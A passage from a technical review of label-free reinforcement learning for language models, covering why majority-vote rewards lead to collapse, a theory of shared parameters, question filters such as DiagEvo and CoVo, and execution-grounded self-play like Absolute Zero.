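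For GRPO with majority votes, Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus for rare answers needs a weight above 1/ln(*G* − 1) for a group of *G* samples, or about 0.37 for 16 samples, if it is added before the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. A bonus added afterwards needs two to three times the weight. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division kept any one answer from taking over. It also raised the share of problems with at least one right answer among 32 samples, but lowered the accuracy of a single answer. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a right answer among the samples but can't make it overtake a wrong one.

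Hwang and Hwang call a problem collapsed once 95% of its samples agree, even if the answer they agree on is right. This sharpening alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls. If the model converged on its initial majority answer to each question and nothing else changed, its accuracy would match that of its initial majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer. The *TTRL* models of Zuo and colleagues exceeded the accuracy of their initial majority vote, but models that collapse end up far below it.

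### Rise and fall on 17,000 problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. Early on, training on votes matched or beat training on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. After that, the vote reward kept rising, but accuracy on all three benchmarks fell, and so did the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers. The model's output also lost randomness faster than in the run with true answers.

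They then varied the training settings one at a time.

| Setting | Result with majority votes |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer samples per question | Stable for one pass through the data |
| 16 samples per question | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 samples per question | Collapse within 180 steps |
| Each batch of 64 questions split into 64 separate updates | Collapse within 20 steps |

Splitting the batch makes the rewards stale, because the votes come from the model as it was before the first of the 64 updates. More surprisingly, taking more samples speeds up the sharpening, even though a larger vote is more reliable. He and colleagues explain that a larger vote also strengthens the signal in favour of the majority. In contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that training on 83 competition problems was steadier with more samples. The two experiments differ in both the model and the size of the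 dataset, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the answers more random, delayed the decline but lowered the peak. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that engineering can only postpone it. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because the settings they tuned didn't include a bonus for rare answers like the one Hwang and Hwang studied. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also reports collapse in label-free training of other models (Qwen3 and Phi4-mini-instruct), and finds that a well-chosen set of true labels substantially eases it.

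An extreme experiment by He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions, fixed one majority vote per question, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero. The benchmark questions weren't in the training data, so sharpening on the training questions must have damaged the model's answers to other questions too.

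### From one problem to 512

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes each. They rewarded the model's confidence in its own response instead of using a majority vote. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's default answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most likely token) stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The default answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two that improved, the response with the highest confidence was usually right even though the default answer was wrong.

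Training on one problem can also change a model's answer to another. In one experiment, a model was trained separately on six problems where its most confident response was mostly wrong, then tested on two other problems. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. But these were the two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them. The result shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but not how often this helps.

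The experiment on dataset size is harder to explain. He and colleagues trained on 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. For each of the three smallest sizes, the result was the same across three random seeds. Training on 32 problems used each one 600 times, whereas training on 16,384 used each about once. The runs with the most repetition were therefore the stable ones, which counts against the idea that repeating a wrong label is harmful in itself.

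Training on a small set of problems improved a model even though nearly all the labels were wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer before training was wrong but had more than 40% of the votes. During training, one or two of the 32 labels were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. He et al. attribute this to sharpening that carries over to other problems. Some of the gain may instead come from learning to state answers in the expected format, since Shao et al. found that rewarding any boxed answer was enough to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

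He et al. suggest that a model trained on a small dataset overfits locally, learning a few isolated answers and otherwise changing little. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057. With 512 problems, the divergence was about twice that, which seems a small difference between a healthy model and a broken one.

GRPO may also stop small runs by itself, since questions with unanimous answers produce no update. The vote reward on 32 problems quickly approached its maximum, so most of the problems must have stopped producing updates. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It would also fit their run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, where vote reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off. They recommend intrinsic rewards for this kind of small test-time training, and think it explains why so many successful reports come from that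 setting.

### How a shared parameter can pull all the answers together

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of dataset size through parameters that affect every question. In a language model, such a parameter might control a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Training on any question in the dataset changes it, whereas a parameter that affects only one question changes only when that question comes up.

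Ding's model gives each question two possible answers, plus and minus. Let *p* be the probability of plus and *z* its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With three samples per vote, training moves *z* on average in proportion to

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor, 2*p* − 1, is the difference between the probability that a sampled plus wins the vote and the probability that a sampled minus does. A sampled plus wins if at least one of the other two samples is also plus, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². A sampled minus wins with probability 1 − *p*². *F* is positive when plus is the favourite and negative when minus is, so each question, taken alone, sharpens towards its favourite, as in the theorem.

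Now give every question a shared parameter *v*, so that question *i* has log-odds

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *λv*

where *u*ᵢ belongs to that question alone and *λ* is the strength of the coupling. Suppose one question has log-odds of 0.5 and another −0.5. They push on *v* by 0.058 and −0.058, which cancel. If sampling noise shifts both questions by 0.1 towards plus, the pushes become 0.067 and −0.047. They no longer cancel, and the remainder moves *v* further towards plus, which increases the imbalance again.

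The shared shift grows in this way as long as *F* increases with confidence, which it does while *z* is between −1.317 and 1.317, or *p* between 0.21 and 0.79. Ding calls this range the unstable window. For questions more certain than this, a shared shift shrinks.

The outcome depends on whether the questions leave the window before the shared shift has grown large enough to flip their answers. With *N* questions, each one gets 1/*N* of the training, so it takes *N* times as long to settle. The shared shift grows at the same speed however many questions there are, so a larger dataset gives it more time. Before the questions leave the window, it grows by a factor of e^Λ, where

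Λ = *λ*² *N* ln(*F*\*/*F*(*a*))

Here *a* is the questions' initial confidence, measured as the size of their log-odds, and *F*\* ≈ 0.096 is the value of *F* at the edge of the window. In Ding's simulations, runs collapsed when Λ exceeded about 2.6. The critical number of questions is then

*N*꜀ ≈ 2.6 / (*λ*² ln(*F*\*/*F*(*a*)))

An initial confidence of 0.5 gives the favoured answer a probability of 62%, and the logarithm is then 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 500. The simulations with these settings gave 536.

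This is close to the size at which He and colleagues first saw collapse, but the match isn't evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the coupling for illustration and didn't measure it in a language model. A coupling of 0.2 would give about 126 questions, and a coupling of 0.05 would give about 2,000.

In the simulations, the initial favourite was right on 80% of the questions. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every question ended with the same answer. Raising the initial confidence from 0.15 to 1.1 moved the critical number from 189 to 8,740. When all the questions started outside the window, none of their answers changed, even in runs ten times as long. Batch size made much less difference.

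In this model, collapse can occur even if wrong labels don't share a direction from the start. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes largely cancel within a single update, but a shared shift could still grow from what remains, and questions with right labels also contribute to it. The model's prediction about the number of samples per vote fits the evidence less well. In the simulations, going from 3 to 16 samples raises the critical number from about 550 to 1,560, whereas He and colleagues found that more samples led to earlier collapse. The two results may still be compatible, because Ding recorded whether a run collapsed and He and colleagues recorded when.

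Ding suggests training in small chunks, or starting with questions on which the model is already confident, but hasn't tested either idea. R-Zero excludes questions on which the model is confident, because its filter keeps only those with 30 to 70% agreement. With two possible answers, all of these would lie inside the unstable window, even with 16 samples per vote. If the theory also holds for real questions, which usually have more than two possible answers, the filter selects the questions most likely to contribute to a shared shift.

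### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then trained small Transformer networks to read six digits and decide whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training on true labels, the networks were right 82 to 92% of the time. Ding continued training them on majority votes alone, in 924 runs with different dataset sizes and random seeds.

Some of the networks couldn't develop a shared shift. They processed each input twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancelled anything that pushed all the answers the same way. Ding then added back a shared parameter at different strengths. At a strength of 1, when the network trains on one question, the shared parameter moves every answer about as far as the rest of the network moves the answer to that question.

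| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| No shared parameter | 0 of 168 |
| Shared parameter, strength 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| Shared parameter, strength 1 or 3 | 335 of 336 |
| Ordinary network | 190 of 252 |

This is good evidence that the shared parameter causes the collapse, at least in these networks, since the rest of the design stayed the same. Dataset size also affected the ordinary networks. One of them collapsed in none of six runs with 16 questions and in all six with 512 or more.

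The theory did much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and initial confidence before the vote training and used them to simulate the outcome. For each combination of network, settings and dataset size, the simulation predicted whether most runs would collapse. It was right for 71% of the combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The predicted risks did rank the runs well. When a collapsed run was paired with a stable one, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk in about 87% of pairs. But the predicted risks were far too low, averaging 46% when 71% of the runs collapsed.

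One ordinary network started out so confident that, according to the theory, a shared shift could barely grow, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding found that the couplings can change a lot during training, which explains some of the theory's errors. The couplings changed only a little in the ordinary networks, so the theory's errors there remain unexplained.

Ding tried to prevent the collapse by rewarding one of the ordinary networks for using both answers equally often across each batch. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs ended with a single answer, compared with seven of eight runs without it, but accuracy still fell to around chance. The networks gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, but followed a rule that had nothing to do with the sums. A check for repeated answers would miss this kind of collapse.

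Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and calls doing so the most important next step. The theory gives a plausible reason why more questions can make collapse more likely, but developers can't yet use it to work out how many questions are safe.

### A language model that answers 0 to every question

Rahman and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, using majority votes as labels. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it answered 0 to every question, and each answer earned the full reward because all the answers agreed.

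They print two of its responses. One question is how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly works out 68.4 grams and then gives 0 as its final answer. The other is how fast a wheel can turn when driven by a torque *τ*₀ against friction of *k* times its speed. The model correctly derives *τ*₀/*k* and again gives 0 as its final answer. The model could evidently still solve these problems. The vote compares only final answers, so it rewards a 0 equally whether or not the reasoning leads to it.

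The vote can't correct this state either, because the answers to every question are now unanimous. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still affects training, and its weight in these experiments was 0.001. A tendency to answer 0 is the kind of shared shift that Ding describes, but Rahman and colleagues didn't measure any couplings, so this collapse could have a different cause.

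Most of the other models trained on votes also failed. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pre-training, kept its gains in both mathematics and science. Rahman and colleagues looked for properties that could predict whether a model will keep its gains before a team commits to training it without labels.

One is how slowly the training reward levels off. They trained models on just eight mathematics problems with true answers. The reward first reached 99% of its maximum after 302 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 170 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 55 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They argue that a model whose reward rises quickly is memorising the answers, while one whose reward rises slowly is learning methods it can use elsewhere. The scores fit this reading, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by the time its reward levelled off, and the Llama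 model had gained 10.8.

The other property is whether the model's written reasoning supports its final answer. Rahman and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to judge this, and found that Llama's right answers in mathematics followed from its reasoning much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, which counts against another explanation they considered, that failing models produce too little variety. Much of Llama's variety came from responses whose reasoning didn't support the answer.

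Llama and Qwen differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The researchers therefore also varied the preparation of a single model, Llama-3.2-3B. They took the model with and without the extra mathematical pre-training from their tests of wrong labels, and fine-tuned each on 43,500 mathematics problems with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Then they trained each resulting version on majority votes.

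| Preparation | Result of training on votes |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | No meaningful gain |
| Extra pre-training, then solutions only | No meaningful gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain |
| Extra pre-training, then full reasoning | Largest gain |

Fine-tuning on full reasoning also slowed the rise of the training reward and made the model's reasoning support its answers more often, as their explanation requires. It probably changed other things, including the model's initial confidence, which matters in Ding's theory. He and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned models lasted longer than their base models when trained on votes, although their fine-tuned Llama model eventually collapsed.

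The experiments with Llama-3.2-3B may have been too short to show whether this preparation prevents collapse or only delays it. Rahman and colleagues' standard run lasts 496 steps. Their Qwen2.5-3B model didn't collapse until after step 500, and the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about twice as long.

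## Filtering questions by the model's agreement with itself

A training loop can try to remove bad questions before it trains on them. Without an outside source to check against, it can only ask the same model again, with more samples, new wording or an older copy of the model, and keep the questions on which the answers agree. These filters can catch labels that won the vote by chance and some ambiguous questions, but they miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

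### Vote bands and the runner-up

R-Zero's pass band, whose removal cost the 4B solver 1.7 points in mathematics, looks only at the winning answer's share of the vote. It treats six votes against four for a single rival the same as six votes against four scattered ones. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, describe a self-play system called DiagEvo that also looks at the runner-up. The solver answers each question 12 times, and the loop keeps the question if two conditions hold:

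1. The winning answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes.
2. It has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second most common answer.

| Votes among 12 answers | Winner's share | Winner ÷ runner-up | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 1 | 50% | 1.2 | No |
| 6, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 50% | 3.0 | Yes |
| 9, 3 | 75% | 3.0 | Yes |
| 11, 1 | 92% | 11.0 | No |

The second condition works best on questions with two equally natural readings. If each answer is equally likely to follow either reading, the band alone keeps such a question 96% of the time, and both conditions together keep it 35% of the time. The improvement is smaller if the solver's answers follow one reading more often. When they follow it three times as often as the other, the band alone keeps the question 61% of the time, and both conditions together keep it 45% of the time.

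On Qwen3-8B-Base, adding the second condition with a ratio of 1.6 raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 70.9% to 72.3%. A looser ratio of 1.2 gave 71.6%, and a stricter one of 2.0 gave 71.3%. Wei, Ding and colleagues suggest that the strict setting removes too many training questions, but they didn't count how many each setting kept. They used 600 questions with true answers to choose the ratio and decide when to stop each run, so a team copying the method would need some true labels.

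Another test measured label accuracy on 200 generated questions per round, using answers that people had checked. In a version with only the band, the share of correct majority votes fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. Adding DiagEvo's memory of past errors raised the fifth-round figure to 72%, and then adding the second condition raised it to 75%. The last increase amounts to six questions and could be chance. The test scored each trained solver's votes on all 200 questions, including any the filter would have removed, so it measures the accuracy of the solver's votes, not how many wrong labels the filter removed.

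The memory accounts for more of DiagEvo's lead over R-Zero (72.3% against 67.8%) than the second condition does. With both conditions but no memory, the average peaked at 69.5%. To build the memory, a separate 4-billion-parameter model compares an attempt whose answer differs from the pseudo-label with one whose answer matches it, and records where their reasoning first differs. In one case, two attempts at a logarithmic equation found the same two candidate solutions, but only one checked them against the original equation. The proposer then wrote new questions that required this kind of check. A later version of the solver correctly rejected −2 as a solution of √(*x* + 6) = *x*, although an earlier version had accepted it.

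This comparison uses the pseudo-label as its reference, so a wrong label can lead the memory to record sound reasoning as an error. The proposer will then write questions to train that reasoning away. The memory also counts an error as mastered once average agreement on the related questions reaches 70%, even if the answers are wrong. Wei, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a shared error can receive strong agreement and pass the filter.

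### Solving the question again

In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), the model receives only a topic name and writes a question, a worked solution and an answer. It then has to reach the same answer twice more:

1. It solves the question in a fresh context, without seeing its earlier solution.
2. It rewords the question and solves the new version.

The first check can catch an answer that seemed right only because the model wrote the question around a particular solution. The second is meant to catch questions whose answer depends on incidental wording. It can miss an ambiguity that the model always resolves the same way, because the model will probably keep its reading of a phrase like "a unique color" when it rewords the question.

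Another filter, the consensus gate, drops a question if every answer sampled from the current model matches the proposed one. This removes trivial questions and those where the model gives the same wrong answer as the proposed one on every attempt, but it keeps questions where the model gives that wrong answer nine times out of ten.

Sick and colleagues added the filters in stages while training Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. The scores are on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

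| Training data | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 37.5% |
| All generated questions | 42.7% |
| Questions that passed both checks | 45.4% |
| Questions that also passed the consensus gate | 47.7% |

They didn't test the two checks separately, so either one may have produced most of the 2.7-point gain. They also didn't measure label accuracy, so some of the gain could come from removing difficult questions rather than wrong answers.

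These gains probably wouldn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because the method uses its labels differently. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, is given the generated solution as a hint. The model is given only the question and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities along its own response. When Sick and colleagues used GRPO on the same data and rewarded responses that matched the generated answer, the MMLU score was 37.3%, slightly below that of the untrained model. Their closest comparison with plain voting is their own version of R-Zero, which scored 43.5% but differs in its questions and training method as well as its filter.

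The hints also make the method look more tolerant of wrong answers than it may be. With the filters off, replacing 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones lowered the score by only 1.9 points, to 40.8%. But in a separate test, the model scored 40.6% when the teacher received no hint. Hints that are wrong most of the time therefore seem about as useful as none. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their checks measure self-consistency and that "consistent errors still enter training".

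Re-solving may still be better at rejecting a wrong label than at correcting one. In Ma and Zhang's tests, when extra responses failed to overturn a wrong vote, it was usually because they didn't agree on any answer. A filter could use that disagreement to drop the question. A weaker solver than theirs may repeat the same wrong answer more often, as the unanimous wrong votes in *Tempo-Zero* suggest.

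### A batch of 100 invented questions

The following example puts one batch through a vote band and a paraphrase check. All its numbers are illustrative. The batch contains four kinds of question:

- 40 sound questions to which the model gives the right answer 70% of the time
- 20 sound questions to which it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time
- 15 ambiguous questions, on which its answers split evenly between two readings
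- 25 trivial questions, which it always answers correctly

On the sound questions, the remaining 30% of answers are scattered, so the vote almost always selects the answer the model gives most often. The band keeps a question if 3 to 7 of ten answers match the vote. The paraphrase check samples one new answer to the original question and one to a reworded version, and keeps the question if both match the vote. The rewording doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. The table shows the expected counts, rounded to whole questions.

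| Kind of question | In the batch | Kept by the band | Kept by the paraphrase check | Kept by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, answered rightly | 40 | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| Sound, shared wrong answer | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 15 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Trivial | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 59 | 21 |
| Share with a correct label | 65% | 50% | 76% | 57% |

The band makes the labels less accurate, because it removes all the trivial questions, whose labels are correct, and almost none of the ambiguous ones. The trivial questions wouldn't have produced a GRPO update anyway. The paraphrase check removes most of the ambiguous questions but keeps every trivial one. Together, the two filters remove most of both kinds, but they also remove 28 of the 40 useful questions. Adding DiagEvo's ratio test to the band would cut the ambiguous questions from 13 to 3 or 4 and hardly affect the sound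 ones, whose losing votes are scattered.

Neither filter changes the ratio between the first two rows, which stays at about two sound questions with a right label for every one with a shared wrong answer. This follows from the assumption that the model gives its favourite answer equally often whether that answer is right or wrong. Real models tend to be more consistent when they are right, and any such difference lets the paraphrase check remove a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. For example, if the model gave its wrong favourites only 50% of the time, the check would keep 5 of the 20 questions with a shared wrong answer instead of 10.

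### Taking the label from another wording or an older model

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses reworded questions to set labels rather than to filter the training data. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each training question, and the model in training answers each version eight times. The majority answer to the original becomes the label for the reworded version, and vice versa. An answer that the model gives to only one wording therefore earns no reward, even if it is the majority answer to that wording.

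The second method takes the votes from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's weights over many training steps. The teacher changes quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A third method combines the first two, using the teacher's votes on one wording of a question to label the other wording. The table gives scores on MATH-500 after training on either MATH (7,500 problems) or DAPO-14k (about 14,000).

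| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B, MATH | Qwen3-4B, DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| Plain majority vote | 79.8 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Vote on the other wording | 81.2 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
| Vote by the slow teacher | 80.8 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| Both | 81.4 | 79.2 | 48.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |

Some of the benefit of rewording comes from having twice as many questions. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on both wordings with ordinary votes, it scored 80.2 in the first column's setting, so swapping the labels added one point. Swapping added 2.2 points for Llama trained on MATH.

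Swapping labels prevented collapse on MATH but not on DAPO-14k. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions in MATH allow more varied rewordings. But the collapse may not have depended on wording. One of their models trained on plain votes ended up answering 0 after correct reasoning, as Rahman and colleagues' model did. A model that does this will also answer 0 to every rewording, so both labels will be 0 and training will reward that answer.

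The slow teacher resists this kind of collapse better because changes in the model take time to affect the labels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the slow teacher's labels became steadily more accurate during training. The accuracy of labels from a teacher that never changed stayed about the same, while the accuracy of labels from plain voting rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. The unchanging teacher also produced weaker models than the slow one. For Llama on DAPO-14k, the MATH-500 score was 45.0 with the unchanging teacher and 49.8 with the slow teacher.

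Wilson and colleagues found that stale votes gave a worse update than fresh ones, but only at one early step, before any collapse. In a longer run, a slightly worse update may be worth accepting to get labels that don't follow the model's latest mistakes. The plotted *Co-rewarding* runs last only about 300 steps, so the teacher may delay collapse without preventing it.

### Whether the reasoning leads to its answer

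Majority votes ignore the reasoning that leads to an answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, try to use it in a method called CoVo. They split each response into steps and, at each one, calculate how probable the model considers every final answer that appeared among its samples. They then compute two quantities:

- **Consistency** is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most probable one.
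- **Volatility** shows how late in the response some other answer was still more probable, as a fraction of its length.

Suppose a response has ten steps, and another answer is more probable at the first and fourth. Its consistency is 0.8. Its volatility is 0.3 because the steps are numbered from zero, which makes the fourth one step 3.

On MMLU, correct responses had an average consistency of 0.82 and an average volatility of 0.31, compared with 0.24 and 0.82 for incorrect responses. These differences are large, but the incorrect responses include rare wrong answers, which a vote would already have rejected. A wrong answer that the model strongly favours is harder to filter out, because it could be the most probable answer from the first step, which would give it high consistency and low volatility. Zhang, Yao and colleagues don't report separate figures for popular wrong answers.

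CoVo groups responses by final answer and represents each response as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward for a group is the length of its average arrow. This reward doesn't depend on how many responses are in the group, so a minority answer can get a higher reward than the majority answer, which can't happen when a method only filters the majority vote.

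But the formula gives volatility little influence. If all the arrows in a group turn by the same angle, the length of their average stays the same, so volatility matters only when it varies within the group. Even then, it can lower the reward by at most 12%, because the angles lie between 0 and 1. CoVo therefore mostly rewards average consistency, and it adds a separate bonus for less predictable reasoning steps.

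CoVo's advantage over plain voting is tiny. On MATH-500, it scored 51.2% with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 51.0% for *TTRL*'s majority-vote reward, a difference of one question in 500. The difference was two questions for Qwen2.5-3B and one for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared the rewards with true answers during training and found that CoVo's stayed accurate while those from voting became unstable. This difference in stability may matter more in longer runs. Replacing the arrows with a simple subtraction, consistency minus volatility, lowered the Llama score by only 0.2 points. Removing the bonus for unpredictable steps raised it by 0.4 points but lowered the scores on several other benchmarks.

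### Hard questions and correct minorities

A stricter filter tends to keep easier questions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely. A vote will usually find the right label, and the question is well worth training on because the model gets it wrong most of the time. But two new answers will both match the label only 16% of the time, compared with 90% for a question the model gets right 95% of the time. Solving at a low temperature, as *On-Policy Self-Training* does, should reduce this bias because the model then gives its most common answer more often. However, when that answer is wrong, the wrong label is also more likely to pass the filter.

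*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes one rule meant to make some use of the uncertain questions. The rule rewards an answer only if it gets a large share of the votes and is well ahead of the other answers. Otherwise no answer earns a positive reward, and the model learns only from answers that the method labels as wrong.

Filters can also keep a question when the correct answer is in the minority. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 contain other errors. The wrong answer has 56% of the votes and 1.8 times as many as the correct one, so the question would pass both of DiagEvo's conditions. Discarding the question would keep training from penalizing the correct answer, but would also discard ten correct solutions. The model can learn from those solutions only if something identifies the minority answer as correct.

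Under GRPO, the penalty for a correct minority grows as the majority grows, which *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies as a reason voting is brittle. If 15 of 16 answers agree on a mistake, the one correct answer has an advantage of −3.9. A filter that keeps only questions with high agreement would keep this question. Such a filter leaves fewer wrong labels, but training on those that remain penalizes the rare correct answers most heavily.

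In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss by following individual problems through *TTRL* training. They counted a problem as degraded if the model's accuracy on it fell, and as learned if the model went from failing it to solving it. Across their models and benchmarks, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned. On MATH-500, the results varied greatly between models.

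| Model | Degraded | Learned | Average accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Lin and colleagues also found that, on the Llama problems that ended up degraded or had been wrong throughout, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the labels were still changing often, but only 3.3% once the labels had settled. This is direct evidence that voting can eliminate correct answers that were once common.

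It doesn't show how often this happens, because choosing problems that ended badly guarantees some decline. The comparison between degraded and learned problems also makes the training look worse than it was, because "learned" leaves out problems the model could already solve sometimes, which must account for most of Qwen3-4B's 36-point gain. Llama's degraded problems can't all have gone from right to wrong, since its accuracy would then be at most 46.2%. Many of the declines must have been partial, unless the two figures come from different points in the run.

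To protect correct answers that lose the vote, Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes while the winning answer keeps changing. In the earlier example where 12 beat 15 by five votes to two, the correct answer 15 would just qualify. This change alone raised Llama's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.3% to 44.1%. Two further changes, which reduce or skip updates on problems with suspicious voting histories, brought the scores to 29.2% and 45.5%. Wrong losing answers also receive the reward, so it preserves several candidates without identifying the correct one.

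## Taking labels from code execution, retrieved documents and proof checkers

A source outside the model can settle which of several competing answers is right, though each source settles only one narrow point. If a program prints 15, the label is 15, no matter how many of the model's answers predicted 12.

| Source | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | What the program printed in that run | The output may change between runs, or the program may not compute what a question in words asks for |
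| Retrieved documents | That the text supports the answer | Other answers may fit the question too, or the text may contain errors |
| Proof checker | That the proof establishes the formal statement | The statement may be trivial, or may not express what its writer meant |

*Tempo-Zero* computed every answer with a simulator but still needed a second check that the frames shown to the solver contained the events the question asked about. When a model writes a program to answer a question written in words, any misreading of the question carries over into the answer key. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem by using the program itself as the question.

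### Absolute Zero

One model plays both roles in Absolute Zero, with a different prompt for each. The simplest kind of task works like this:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input.
2. An executor runs the program on the input, and the output becomes the label.
3. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output.
4. The solver earns a reward if its prediction equals the label, while the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.
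5. Training updates the shared model on both roles.

Suppose the proposer writes a function that reverses a list and adds up the first, third and fifth elements, with the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The executor returns 12, which becomes the label even if the proposer expected something else. Two other kinds of task ask for an input that produces a given output, or for a program that fits a set of examples. These tasks can have several right answers, and the executor can accept any of them by running the code and checking the result, while an answer key with a single entry would accept only one.

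*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* examined what this training does to Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The proposer's questions became harder over time, and the solver wrote longer responses. The model's entropy, the randomness of its token choices, fell steadily. It fell more slowly when the researchers stopped updating the proposer, probably because the shared model then received updates from only one role. The proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's.

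Correct labels therefore don't prevent sharpening, though they do steer it towards right answers. With a few attempts per problem, the trained models solved more benchmark problems than the original ones. With many attempts, the original models solved slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper argues that self-play can't produce solutions to which the original model gives no probability. A language model gives every string some probability, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too rare to turn up in sampling. That limit could shift during training if practice on easier tasks makes rare solutions more common.

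### Weakening the gate and the reward separately

In Absolute Zero, the executor filters out broken programs and supplies the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in *Survive or Collapse* to find out which one keeps training stable.

The data gate controls which generated tasks enter the training pool. When it is on, the executor runs each program twice, and the task enters only if both runs succeed and give the same output. Every response that the system can parse enters the pool when the gate is off.

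The second job is reward grounding, which concerns how the loop scores answers. A grounded solver gets a reward when its answer matches the executor's output. An ungrounded solver's reward for an answer is the fraction of its 16 answers that agree with that answer, so an answer that appears 12 times gets 0.75. The proposer always gets a higher reward when the solver fails, but failure is judged against the executor's output if the proposer is grounded and against the proposer's own predicted output if it is not.

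Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps on seven of the eight combinations. They then repeated the runs in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, in which every valid program returns a single whole number. The table gives accuracy at predicting outputs.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
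| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own prediction | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own prediction | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own prediction | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In the last run with the gate on, the executor only removed programs that crashed or gave inconsistent results, and its outputs never entered a reward. In Python, the model still finished within four points of the fully grounded one. In this setting, ensuring that each question had exactly one answer helped far more than using the executor's outputs in the reward.

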